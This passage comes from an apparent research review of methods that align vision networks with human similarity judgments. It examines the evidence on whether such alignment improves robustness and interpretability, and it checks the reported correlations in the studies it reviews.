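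According to the supplement, most of the improvement in learning from few examples also comes from the unaligned teacher and the way of transferring its similarities. Fitting the teacher to human judgments first adds a small but consistent advantage, with better results in 80 of 110 combinations. Muttenthaler and colleagues think the human data matter more on BREEDS, because some students did better than the teacher on one of the four benchmarks, but they call this evidence only suggestive.

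The robustness gains are mostly on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify and people find easier. Accuracy on it rose by 5.6 percentage points on average and by up to 9.5. Its creators call the images adversarial, but nobody altered them to fool a particular network, so ImageNet-A does not test resistance to the small worst-case perturbations that adversarial training guards against. A network could improve on it while still making distinctions that people cannot see.

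### Is a more human-like representation more interpretable?

The *Nature* abstract describes the work as "paving the way towards more robust, interpretable and human-aligned artificial intelligence systems". The press release, *When AI “thinks” like us* (2025), from Muttenthaler's Max Planck institute, MPI CBS, makes stronger claims. In it, Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind calls the representations "more human-like, and therefore more interpretable". The release also says that AligNet makes AI less of a "black box".

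Neither the paper nor its supplement tests whether fine-tuning makes the network more interpretable. The supplement's mention of interpretability refers to two-dimensional plots of the network's representations of 85,000 photographs. In these plots, animals and food are clearly separate from furniture, clothing and musical instruments after fine-tuning. A reader may well find such a plot easier to follow, but nobody measured whether it helps people understand or predict anything the network does.

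The supplement reports an experiment with 49 people. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared two versions of ViT-B, one fine-tuned with the aligned teacher and one with the unaligned teacher, and picked the 200 pairs of images on which they disagreed most. Both images in a pair came from the same category. Participants rated how similar the two images were in content, and were told to ignore superficial visual features. Their ratings correlated at 0.64 with the aligned version's similarities and at −0.12 with the unaligned version's, and every participant gave higher ratings to the pairs that the aligned version placed closer together. This is good evidence that the human data changed the representation in the intended way, but participants were never asked to predict what the network would do with an image.

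There is still a reasonable case that training on human similarity judgments can make networks more interpretable. A network can share people's classes without responding similarly to similar images, and training on similarity judgments addresses that gap. If a network represents lizards much as it represents other animals, a person's expectations about a new lizard are more likely to be right. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) offers some indirect support, since it finds that networks whose coarse similarities match people's tend to have more interpretable features.

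### Changing distances without changing classes

A linear map like the teacher's can thoroughly rearrange a representation without changing its equivalence classes, the sets of images that produce identical activations. If two images produce the same activations x, both become Wx + b, so the map cannot separate them. If W is invertible, the map also cannot merge images with different activations, because Wx + b = Wy + b implies x = y.

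For example, a stage might have two activations, one for green texture and one for being an animal. The map divides the first by 4 and multiplies the second by 4.

| Image | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | (4, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Leaf | (4, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (1, 1) | (0.25, 4) |
| Noise that is a metamer of the lizard | (4, 1) | (1, 4) |

The map increases the lizard's distance from the leaf from 1 to 4 and reduces its distance from the dog from 3 to 0.75. The distance between the leaf and the dog grows from 3.16 to 4.07. An odd-one-out test would now group the two animals, as people do. But the patch of noise still has the same activations as the lizard, so the map has brought it closer to the dog too. Full fine-tuning had a similar effect on ViT-B, where lizards were originally close to some plants and fruits and ended up close to other animals.

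A non-invertible W would merge some classes, which might remove distinctions that people cannot see, but it could not split any. The penalty makes such a W unlikely because it pulls W toward a multiple of the identity, which is invertible. Real metamers match only approximately, and W can magnify the small difference that remains, but a more exact metamer would still be a metamer after W is applied.

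In the Levels results, a linear map alone raised SigLIP's agreement with people on coarse triplets from 46.9% to 68.2%, and full fine-tuning added only 0.3 points. So a network can go from poor to excellent agreement with people on this test while all its metamers remain metamers. ViT-B gained much less from a linear map, so its representation needed other changes. Those changes may have altered its metamer classes, but a nonlinear map can also rearrange distances without merging or splitting classes.

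Full fine-tuning can change the classes, because it alters the stages that come before the representation. But the AligNet loss does not directly penalise metamers that people fail to recognise. It depends only on how the network represents ImageNet photographs, which do not include noise-like metamers. A network could reach the lowest possible loss and still represent a lizard and a patch of noise the same way. Fine-tuning might remove such metamers as a side effect, but this would have to be tested.

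No one seems to have published an experiment in which people try to recognise metamers of a network trained on human similarity judgments. The nearest thing is the scene-metamer experiment by Raina and colleagues, in which DreamSim helped to predict people's answers. DreamSim was trained on people's choices between pairs of images, but Raina and colleagues used it to measure images from another program and did not search for images that DreamSim itself cannot distinguish. Since the AligNet networks are public, someone could make metamers of ViT-B before and after fine-tuning, with the version from the unaligned teacher as a control.

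One result in the supplement suggests that people's sense of appearance may be largely separate from what networks learn from AligNet. Fine-tuning changed the scores of the networks' early layers by less than two percentage points on BAPPS, a set of human judgments about small distorted image patches.

### Other kinds of human data

An earlier method trains networks on where people find the useful information in an image. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared people with 84 networks trained on ImageNet and found that the more accurate networks tended to match people less closely in which parts of the image they relied on. Their "neural harmonizer" trains a network to name objects while giving weight to the regions that matter to people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which also presents this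 work, reports that the harmonizer improves both accuracy and agreement with people. This training may bring some invariances closer to human ones, since a network that ignores the background will not respond to changes in it. It does little to teach the network which changes to the object itself should go unnoticed.

Different judgments also produce different kinds of alignment. In *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain*, Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) used electrical activity recorded on the scalp to identify which of 200 images a person was looking at. They trained a second network to match the brain signals to an image network's representations. When the image network was DINOv2, tuning it on the DreamSim judgments raised accuracy from 20.6% to 41.9%. Networks aligned by the harmonizer, or by a linear map fitted to THINGS, did about as well as unaligned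 ones. Each image appeared for only a tenth of a second, and Rajabi and colleagues suggest that the DreamSim judgments capture the similarity people notice at a glance. The benefit mostly disappeared when they tested on a person whose recordings were not in the training data, with DINOv2 going from 9.3% to 10.2%.

Similarity judgments also depend on the instructions. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) extended odd-one-out training to short video clips and asked participants to focus on what the people in the clips were doing. Participants told to focus on the setting would presumably have judged the same clips differently. The other images on view can also change which images seem similar. A lizard may seem close to a leaf among photographs of a rainforest, but close to a dog among photographs of pets. AligNet cannot capture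 this effect because it gives each image one fixed representation, a limitation that Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) addresses this limitation by making the similarity of two images depend on a third image that serves as context.

### Tasks that get worse

The supplement shows several losses in performance, although the press release says that the AligNet networks "exhibit no loss in performance". One-shot accuracy fell in 8 of the 40 combinations. The SigLIP networks became slightly worse at recognising corrupted photographs and artistic renditions of objects, and for the newer SigLIP2 the effect on unusual images was negligible or harmful. DINOv1 got significantly worse at one part of BAPPS. These losses are small compared with the gains, but they suggest that this training helps strong networks less and sometimes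 harms them.

Cruder methods reduce performance on other tasks more. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) began with a linear map that only maximised agreement with the THINGS answers, and as Rajabi and colleagues point out, such maps make representations worse for other tasks. This is probably because THINGS mostly reflects broad categories, so the map emphasises the difference between animals and tools at the expense of the difference between two breeds of dog. The paper's solution, gLocal, also preserves the similarities among close neighbours, and maintains or slightly improves performance on other tasks. But even the gentler map in the AligNet supplement lowered the agreement of ViT-S, a smaller version of ViT-B, from 51.3% to 43.4% on fine triplets.

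Fine-tuning a network directly on the THINGS answers, without the teacher, also did badly. In nearly every setting that Muttenthaler and colleagues tried, it made the network worse than the original at learning ImageNet categories from one example. The fine-tuned networks also agreed with people less than AligNet networks did, even on THINGS itself, because they overfitted to its 1,854 photographs.

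Results are more encouraging for DreamSim-style judgments. In *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested how networks tuned on such judgments perform on a range of other tasks. In Rajabi and colleagues' summary, the networks improved at object counting, image retrieval and segmentation. Sundaram and colleagues describe performance on the remaining tasks, including medical imaging, as "widely preserved".

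Conversely, training for accuracy can make a network less like people. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) compared vision transformers with human ratings of distorted photographs. Larger models, longer training, and stronger augmentation and regularisation usually improve classification, but each reduced agreement with the human ratings.

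## Testing whether aligned models are easier to understand

Fel and colleagues suggested that aligning vision models with human perception could make them more interpretable, as did Muttenthaler and colleagues. In their 2026 conference abstract, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre call this hypothesis "largely untested". To test it, they measured how well people understand a model using feature interpretability, which is how well a person who has seen examples of a feature can say where it will respond or what it stands for.

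*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a longer paper from the same group, reports the full experiment, the most direct test so far of whether models that agree with people are easier to understand. The experiment was designed to address problems with earlier ones.

### Guessing which image activates a unit

Earlier experiments tested people on single units, such as one filter of a convolutional network. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants the images that activated a unit most and least, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Participants were right 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% when they were feature visualisations, which are synthetic images optimised to activate the unit. Without examples, their accuracy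 was close to the chance level of 50%. The samples were small, with ten people in one experiment and 23 in another, and all the units came from one network, GoogLeNet.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave the same task to more than 1,900 online workers, using 767 units from nine models. With photographs as examples, people scored about 80% on every model, and no newer model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Models that classified images more like people do were not easier to interpret either.

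People understood the units less well than even 80% accuracy suggests, because they were choosing between two photographs from the extremes of each unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs for two of the models, accuracy fell sharply.

*Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that uses DreamSim, the similarity measure tuned on human judgments. The program chooses the photograph that looks more like the strongly activating examples and less like the weakly activating ones. Its average scores for the models in the human experiments correlated at 0.98 with people's. Across 835 models, more accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. However, an untrained network also scored well above chance, which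 suggests that a high score does not require a meaningful feature.

People can also do well at the task without understanding the unit. Suppose the images that activate a unit least all show corn, and so does one of the two new photographs. The answer must be the other photograph, whatever the unit responds to. To measure this effect, Colin and colleagues repeated the task for two of the nine models, replacing the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of each unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about what activates it. Participants still chose correctly on 60.0% of trials for ResNet50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

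In the original experiment, ResNet50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 and 26.4 points, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. But a higher baseline leaves less room for improvement. ResNet50 gained 23 of a possible 40 points (58%) and the transformer 26.4 of a possible 46.4 (57%), which are nearly equal. The control shows that raw scores from this task are not comparable between models, but it doesn't establish which of the two is more interpretable.

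### Sparse autoencoders

Another problem with testing single units is that many respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction across many units. For example, a stage with two units could represent dogs as (1, 0), teapots as (0, 1) and wheels as (0.7, 0.7). The first unit then responds to both dogs and wheels, which will confuse a person who looks only at that unit.

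A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover such directions. It approximates the activations x of a stage as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a learned direction and zᵢ is the strength of that feature for the current input. There are many more features than units, but only a few may be active at once. In the toy example, (1.4, 1.4) could be a mixture of dog and teapot, but if only one feature may be active, the best description is "wheel" with a strength of 2. Training adjusts the directions so that the sum reproduces the activations as accurately as possible. No one tells the autoencoder what the features should mean, and people have to work that out from examples.

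Some evidence suggests that directions are easier to interpret than units. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) found that the images that most activated a direction looked more alike, on average, than those that most activated a unit. They identified the directions with a clustering method, which did better than a sparse autoencoder. The comparison relied on an automated similarity measure and an early layer of one network, so it doesn't show how well people would understand the features of a modern model.

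Colin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the last stage of each of six vision transformers. Each autoencoder had ten times as many features as the stage had units, and could use at most 38 features for any one image patch. The autoencoders reproduced 71% to 90% of the variance in the activations. When the researchers retrained each autoencoder from a different random start, 50% to 84% of the original features reappeared, depending on the model. Leaving out the features that did not reappear changed the models' scores on the location task described below by at most 3.3 points. But people in this experiment still interpret the autoencoder's features, and the autoencoder captures only part of what the model represents.

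### Where a feature responds and what it represents

Two of the six models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, are supervised, meaning they learned from category labels. The other four, CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, are foundation models, which learn from large image collections without a fixed list of labels so that they can serve many purposes. All four are about the same size as ViT-B.

Colin and colleagues chose comparable features by taking one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories and selecting the three features that contributed most to a classifier's answer for each photograph. This gave 1,677 trials per model. Participants saw a synthetic visualisation of the feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps showing which parts of those photographs it responded to. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the quality checks.

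In the location task, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. This requires them to have some idea of the feature, because there is no second photograph to eliminate. The score depends on the heatmap value at the clicked pixel. If p is the share of pixels with a value no higher than that, and p_μ is the corresponding share for the heatmap's mean value, the score is

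s = 0.5 · p / p_μ, if p < p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

For example, a feature that responds to a small part of the photograph might have 80% of its pixels below the mean, so p_μ = 0.8. A click on a pixel with a higher activation than 90% of the others then scores 0.75. If the activation is more spread out and p_μ = 0.5, a click at the same percentile scores 0.9.

A score of 0.5 means that the person clicked on a pixel with average activation. Colin and colleagues call this chance, but random clicking doesn't always average 0.5. Random clicks fall on every percentile equally often, so their average score is 0.75 − 0.5p_μ, which is 0.5 for the spread-out feature and 0.35 for the concentrated one. The scale therefore makes scores roughly comparable across models, but the chance level still varies.

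In the description task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Plausibility, measured with CLIP, is how well a description matches the parts of the nine photographs where the feature responds most. Descriptions paired with the wrong features had an average plausibility of 0.19. Agreement, measured with a language model, is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

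The table combines these results with the human alignment measurements from the conference abstract. Location scores and both kinds of alignment are percentages. Coarse alignment is agreement with people's odd-one-out choices on THINGS. Fine alignment is agreement with people's judgments of closely similar images in NIGHTS, the dataset DreamSim learned from.

| Model | Location | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence | Coarse alignment | Fine alignment |
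|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 47.5 | 85.2 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 50.6 | 83.9 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 41.9 | 86.8 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 43.3 | 87.8 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 50.7 | 83.5 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 40.8 | 85.1 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on location, plausibility and agreement. Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their understanding, since they were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on location and agreement.

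The smaller supervised model, ViT-S, scored only slightly higher on location than the foundation models CLIP and DINOv3. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B still came first, but CLIP and DINOv3 scored higher than ViT-S. The finding that supervised models are more interpretable than foundation models of the same size therefore depends on ViT-B alone. The choice of features may also have favoured ViT-B, because the researchers selected features that were important for naming ImageNet categories, and the supervised models had learned to name categories. Features that matter more for other tasks might give a different result.

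### What went with interpretability

Colin and colleagues then calculated how strongly the models' interpretability scores correlated with other properties. An asterisk marks the correlations they report as significant at the 5% level.

| Property of the model | Location | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Dividing a scene into labelled regions | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
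| Grouping the parts of one object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Overlap with the regions people attend to | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Fine alignment, NIGHTS | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Fine alignment, Levels | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Coarse alignment, THINGS | 0.84* | 0.85* | 0.85* |
| Coarse alignment, Levels | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Locality of activation | 0.91* | 0.99* | 0.82* |

Agreement with people about broad categories predicted interpretability on THINGS. On the coarse triplets of Levels, the correlations were positive but not significant. Agreement about fine differences did not predict interpretability, nor did relying on the same parts of an image as people do.

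The best predictor was locality, which is how far a feature's activation is concentrated in a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measure it with

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where x is the list of n heatmap values, ‖x‖₁ is their sum and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, (1, 0, 0, 0) gives H = 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) gives 0.59 and (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 0. The formula ignores where the active pixels are, so two adjacent pixels score the same as two at opposite corners. An additional measure, based on how well the heatmaps compress, is more sensitive to grouping. More compressible heatmaps went with higher scores on all three measures, but only the correlation with agreement was significant.

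People can presumably find and name something more easily when it occupies one part of an image. But some of the measurements may also favor local features. The researchers use the same heatmap method to measure locality and to score the clicks, and they judge descriptions against small crops around each heatmap's peak, which suit concentrated features. However, plausibility scores were similar when descriptions were judged against whole photographs, and the score for agreement between descriptions does not use heatmaps. The imperfect chance level cannot explain the result either, because it works against concentrated features.

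Zimmermann and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2023 by comparing units within each model, and found no reliable relationship. Correlations between the local contrast of a unit's activation and its interpretability ranged from −0.24 to 0.14. Both results can be true, since a property that distinguishes one model from another need not distinguish features within a model. The 2023 experiment also used single units and the flawed forced-choice task. Comparing concentrated and diffuse features within each of the six transformers would show whether locality helps people understand a particular feature.

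### How much can six models show?

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* describes its coefficients as Spearman correlations, which depend only on how the models rank. The published values don't fit that description. With six models and no ties, a Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (6 × 35)

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The sum of d² is always even, so the possible values nearest to 0.84 are 0.83 and 0.89. The reported values of 0.91 and 0.99 for locality are also impossible.

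The published scores give a Pearson correlation of 0.84 between coarse alignment on THINGS and location, which matches the reported figure. The conference abstract also gives 0.84 and calls it r, the usual symbol for Pearson's coefficient. The Spearman correlation, which uses ranks instead of scores, is 0.77 (the squared rank differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/210). With six models, a Spearman correlation has to reach 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and 0.77 has a p-value of about 0.10.

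The Spearman correlation of 0.77 is fragile because it depends heavily on a difference of a tenth of a point between two models' location scores. In the longer paper, CLIP scores 79.7 and DINOv3 scores 79.6. Colin and colleagues round DINOv3's score to 80 in the abstract, which puts it above CLIP and would lower the correlation to 0.60. The 0.77 figure is the better estimate because it uses the unrounded scores.

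Pearson correlation is a valid choice, and its p-value of 0.036 is correct if the usual assumptions hold. But the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.98. The coefficients for agreement between descriptions look like a mistake. They match the coefficients for plausibility on both coarse datasets, but the scores in the table above give a Pearson correlation of about 0.58 between agreement and THINGS, not 0.85.

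The table above contains 27 correlations, so one or two would be expected to reach the 5% level by chance even if none of the relationships were real. A strict correction for 27 tests requires a p-value below about 0.002, which only the correlation between locality and plausibility meets. This correction is stricter than necessary because the three interpretability measures are closely related, but the THINGS result is still best treated as a promising lead.

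The same caution applies to the correlations that were not significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs other tasks, but six models are too few to rule out a relationship as strong as the −0.48 correlation between accuracy and location. Zimmermann and colleagues found almost the same correlation, about −0.5, across 835 models in 2024, although they used an automated version of the forced-choice task, so their study isn't a direct replication.

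### Similar judgments and matching classes

Even a precise correlation between models would not show that alignment makes features easier to understand. Training on category labels could produce both coarse agreement with people and features that people can name. Other comparisons suggest that coarse alignment is at most part of the explanation. CLIP and ViT-B have almost identical coarse alignment, but their location scores differ by 6.3 points. DINOv3 scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2, although its coarse alignment is only 1.4 points higher. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, so locality fits this difference better than coarse alignment does, though the two models also differ in other ways.

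The experiment also doesn't test whether a model's equivalence classes match people's. Its alignment measures rely on similarity judgments, which a model can match while treating a patch of noise as equivalent to a lizard. Colin and colleagues suggest that coarse similarity reflects a model's invariances, but they did not measure them.

Participants saw only ordinary photographs when they had to locate a feature, so they never encountered the groupings that metamers reveal. A sparse autoencoder calculates its features from the activations at one stage of a model, so two images with identical activations there also have identical features. If a patch of noise is a metamer of a lizard photograph, a feature that responds to the lizard's eye is equally active for the noise. A participant who could reliably find that feature in photographs would have no way to find it in the noise. Researchers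 could add metamers to the task to test how far people's understanding extends beyond natural images.

Features can also respond to differences that people do not. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) cites evidence that small changes to the input can alter an autoencoder's features without materially changing the model's activations. This evidence comes from language models. If the same happens in vision models, a feature might be easy to locate in ordinary photographs but respond unpredictably to slightly altered copies.

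### Are robust models easier to understand?

Adversarial training allows a more controlled test, because researchers can train the same architecture with and without it. It is also relevant to the original proposal about equivalence classes, since Feather and colleagues found that it makes late-stage metamers easier for people to recognise.

The belief that robust models are more interpretable is not new. *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity* (2022) summarises earlier studies in which explanations of adversarially trained networks were less noisy and emphasised shapes and other visible features more. But *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) had already pointed out that claims that these networks are aligned with humans rested mostly on visualisations. A clearer visualisation may look more convincing without helping anyone predict what the network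 will do.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with people in 2023 by including both a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet50. People shown feature visualisations as examples did significantly better with the adversarially trained network. Photographs were much more helpful than visualisations, and with photographs, none of the differences among the nine models was large enough to matter in practice. Adversarial training therefore seems to have made the visualisations more useful without making the units much easier to understand. This is evidence against a simple link between better-matched classes and interpretable features, but it comes from one pair of networks and the task that people can partly solve by elimination.

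*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) approaches the question without human participants, by comparing ResNet18 networks trained to withstand perturbations of different sizes. Sparse autoencoders reproduced the activations of more robust networks more accurately with the same number of active features. The paper interprets this as a sign of less superposition, which might make individual units easier to understand.

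However, accurate reconstruction may not be a good substitute for a test with people. Among the six transformers in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, the models whose activations the autoencoders reproduced best tended to have lower location scores. The correlation calculated from the published values is −0.76, which is not significant with six models. This pattern could arise if autoencoders that capture less of a model leave out the parts that are hardest to interpret.

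### The missing experiment

A better test would measure how interpretable one network's features are before and after training it on human similarity judgments. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, although Colin and colleagues recommend odd-one-out judgments as a training signal. The AligNet networks would suit this test, and the version that learned from an unaligned teacher could serve as a control.

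Researchers would have to train new sparse autoencoders for each version, preferably several times, since many features change from one run to the next. They would also need to test many features. In a pilot with 80 units, Colin and colleagues found that fully testing 30 units gave a more stable estimate of a model's score than testing all 80 with three trials on a single image. Researchers would need several networks too, because one might respond unusually to the training.

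The experiment should also measure locality. If aligned networks have more local features as well as higher scores, the human judgments might help only by making features more local, in which case researchers could train for locality directly. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) gives some reason to think this can work. It reports that a penalty favouring sparse activations improved computed measures of interpretability, which it had checked against human judgments.

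Another version of the network should receive only an invertible linear map fitted to human judgments, which would leave its equivalence classes unchanged. The map could still change the features a sparse autoencoder finds, because the autoencoder prioritizes directions in which activations vary most. If people understood those features better, the improvement would have to come from the change in similarities.

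## Models that give human answers using different information

A network can learn to give the same answers as people while using different information. When a person and a network both label a photograph "horse", the person has presumably looked at the animal, but the network may have relied on a watermark that was common on the horse photographs in its training data. Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* to argue that researchers should find out which features produced the answers before they call two systems similar. Knowing these features also helps researchers predict the network's errors, such as labelling a watermarked cow "horse".

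### Which parts of a face matter

Ordinary photographs make it hard to test whether a model and a person use the same information, because the features in them tend to occur together. Daube and colleagues used a generative model of faces, a program that builds each face from separate settings for three-dimensional shape and surface texture. Since they knew every setting, they could work out which settings predicted a person's answers and which predicted a network's.

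The 14 participants worked at the same institute and knew the four colleagues who served as targets. On each trial, a participant saw six random faces, picked the one that best matched their memory of a given colleague, and rated the likeness from 1 to 6. Each participant did 1,800 trials per colleague.

Daube and colleagues trained five networks with the same basic architecture on millions of images from the face generator, each for a different task. The first learned to place images of the same person close together, the second to name 2,004 individuals, and the third to name other properties too, such as age and expression. The fourth, an autoencoder, learned to compress an image into 512 numbers and reconstruct it. The fifth, a view-invariant autoencoder, learned to reconstruct the front view of a face from an image taken at any angle.

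For each participant and colleague, they fitted a weighted sum of a network's most compressed activations to the ratings, then tested it on other trials. They did the same with the shape settings, the texture settings and pixelPCA, a simple baseline that describes an image by its position along the 512 directions in which pixel values vary most.

The view-invariant autoencoder predicted the ratings best, with the ordinary autoencoder close behind. Both did about as well as the shape settings, and the probabilities that they did better were 0.75 and 0.65, respectively. The other three networks clearly did worse than the shape settings, and the texture settings could not predict the ratings at all.

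Daube and colleagues also measured redundancy, the information about a participant's ratings that a network's predictions share with predictions from face shape. The networks that predicted ratings better also overlapped more with shape. A network that relied on something unrelated to shape might still have predicted many ratings correctly, but its overlap would have been small. Adding the shape settings to either autoencoder's activations did not improve its predictions, so the activations already contained the useful information about shape. In this experiment, the better models mostly gave human answers because they used the same features as people.

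The baseline, pixelPCA, is the best example of similar predictions that hide a difference. It predicted the ratings almost as well as the ordinary autoencoder (the probability that the autoencoder did better was 0.86), and its predictions also overlapped with shape. But two further tests distinguished the two models. In the first, Daube et al. used the ratings from people and from each model to reconstruct the face shape that each would rate as most like a given colleague. The autoencoders' reconstructions resembled people's more closely than pixelPCA's did.

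In the second test, 12 new participants identified the colleagues' faces after the program had turned them 30° to either side, aged them to 80 or changed their sex. PixelPCA matched people's accuracy much less closely than the autoencoders did on the turned faces, but slightly more closely than the view-invariant autoencoder did on the aged faces.

This is probably because the original ratings were all of faces seen from the front under fixed lighting. In these images, a wider jaw always changes roughly the same pixels, so pixel values are a good substitute for shape. When the head turns, the jaw falls on different pixels and the fitted weights no longer apply. A test restricted to front views would have made pixelPCA look like a good model of how people recognise faces.

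The participants' ratings also differed. The best models predicted a participant's ratings better than other people's ratings did, because each model had weights fitted to that participant. A network may therefore use the same features as one person but not another.

### The same odd one out for different reasons

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden differences between humans and a neural network in the odd-one-out task. They took the human answers in THINGS and generated 20 million answers from the second-to-last stage of VGG-16. They described each set of answers with a small number of dimensions, 68 for the human answers and 70 for the network's. Every image has a weight on each dimension, and the similarity of two images is the dot product of their weights. The weights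 cannot be negative and most are close to zero, which encourages each dimension to stand for one recognisable property, such as "food" or "green".

Two raters judged what each dimension stood for, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. They agreed on 82% of dimensions, and a third rater settled the rest. Semantic dimensions, which concern what a thing is or what it is for, dominated the human set. VGG-16 had more visual dimensions, such as colour or roundness, and more that mixed the two. Five human dimensions and six of VGG-16's remained unclear. Four other networks also had more visual and mixed dimensions than people, though the tendency was weaker in CLIP, which learned from captions.

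Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and recalculated the probability of a choice to find out which dimensions mattered for it. Suppose two systems must choose among a lemon, a banana and a hammer. Each system has one dimension for food and one for yellow, and the hammer has zero weight on both.

| | System that relies on food | System that relies on yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of lemon and banana (food, yellow) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
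| Probability of choosing the hammer | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The same without the food dimension | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The same without the yellow dimension | 0.96 | 0.58 |

The two systems give the same answer with the same confidence, and only removing a dimension reveals that they use different information. They give different answers on other images. For a lemon, a strawberry and a yellow taxi, the first system chooses the taxi and the second chooses the strawberry.

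Mahner and colleagues compared the dimensions behind people's and VGG-16's choices on a random sample of ten million triplets. People and the network often made the same choice based on very different dimensions. Semantic dimensions mattered most for people's choices, and visual and mixed ones for the network's.

Similarities computed from the human dimensions had a correlation of 0.55 with those computed from the network's dimensions. A few pairs of human and network dimensions matched closely, with correlations up to 0.80, but even these pairs differed on some images. In one pair that seemed to represent animals, the network's dimension was weak for some animals and strong for cages and mesh.

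This is also a reason for caution when interpreting features. Mahner and colleagues had checked the network's dimensions with heatmaps, with synthetic images that maximised each dimension, and with photographs in which they changed the colour, shape or background. All three methods largely supported the labels people had given. The exceptions became clear only when they looked for images on which the human and network dimensions disagreed. The dimension labelled "animal", for example, unexpectedly responded to a cage.

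The finding that people rely mainly on semantic information and networks on visual information may depend on the task. People judging similarity have time to consider what objects are for, whereas VGG-16 had learned to name them. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people, too, may rely mainly on visual information when they recognise an object.

### Can a good fit identify the right model?

Fitting a model to human answers can also hide differences between models. Daube and colleagues fitted weights for each participant, and Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear map to THINGS. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) used simulated participants with known representations to test whether such fits can identify the right model.

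The researchers first fitted a matrix to the THINGS answers for each of 20 networks and adjusted each network's temperature so that its answers varied as much as people's do. They then used one network in place of a human participant to generate answers to new triplets. They fitted new matrices to these answers for all 20 networks, including the one that had produced them, and tested how well each network predicted answers about images left out of the fit. If the method worked, the network that had produced the answers would predict them best.

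With 20 candidates, guessing would be right 5% of the time. The method identified the right network in fewer than 20% of simulations with a few thousand triplets, fewer than 50% with 100,000, and fewer than 80% with 4.2 million. Adding ten more networks reduced accuracy on the largest dataset to about 70%. Among the 30 networks, the method correctly identified whether a convolutional network or a transformer had produced the answers only 70.3% of the time.

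The errors followed a pattern, with one version of CLIP often predicting other networks' answers better than those networks did themselves. Four of the 20 networks had an average rank below second place in predicting their own answers.

Avitan and Golan's accuracy figures for real human answers help explain this. The table gives the percentage of THINGS answers that each of five networks predicted correctly, and the average for all 20, as the fit becomes more flexible.

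| Network | No fitting | One weight per activation | Map to 30 dimensions | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 53.7 | 55.6 | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 47.8 | 55.8 | 59.4 | 59.6 |
| VGG19 | 46.8 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 55.7 |
| DINOv2 | 41.3 | 52.8 | 57.2 | 56.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 36.9 | 39.9 | 51.2 | 50.7 |
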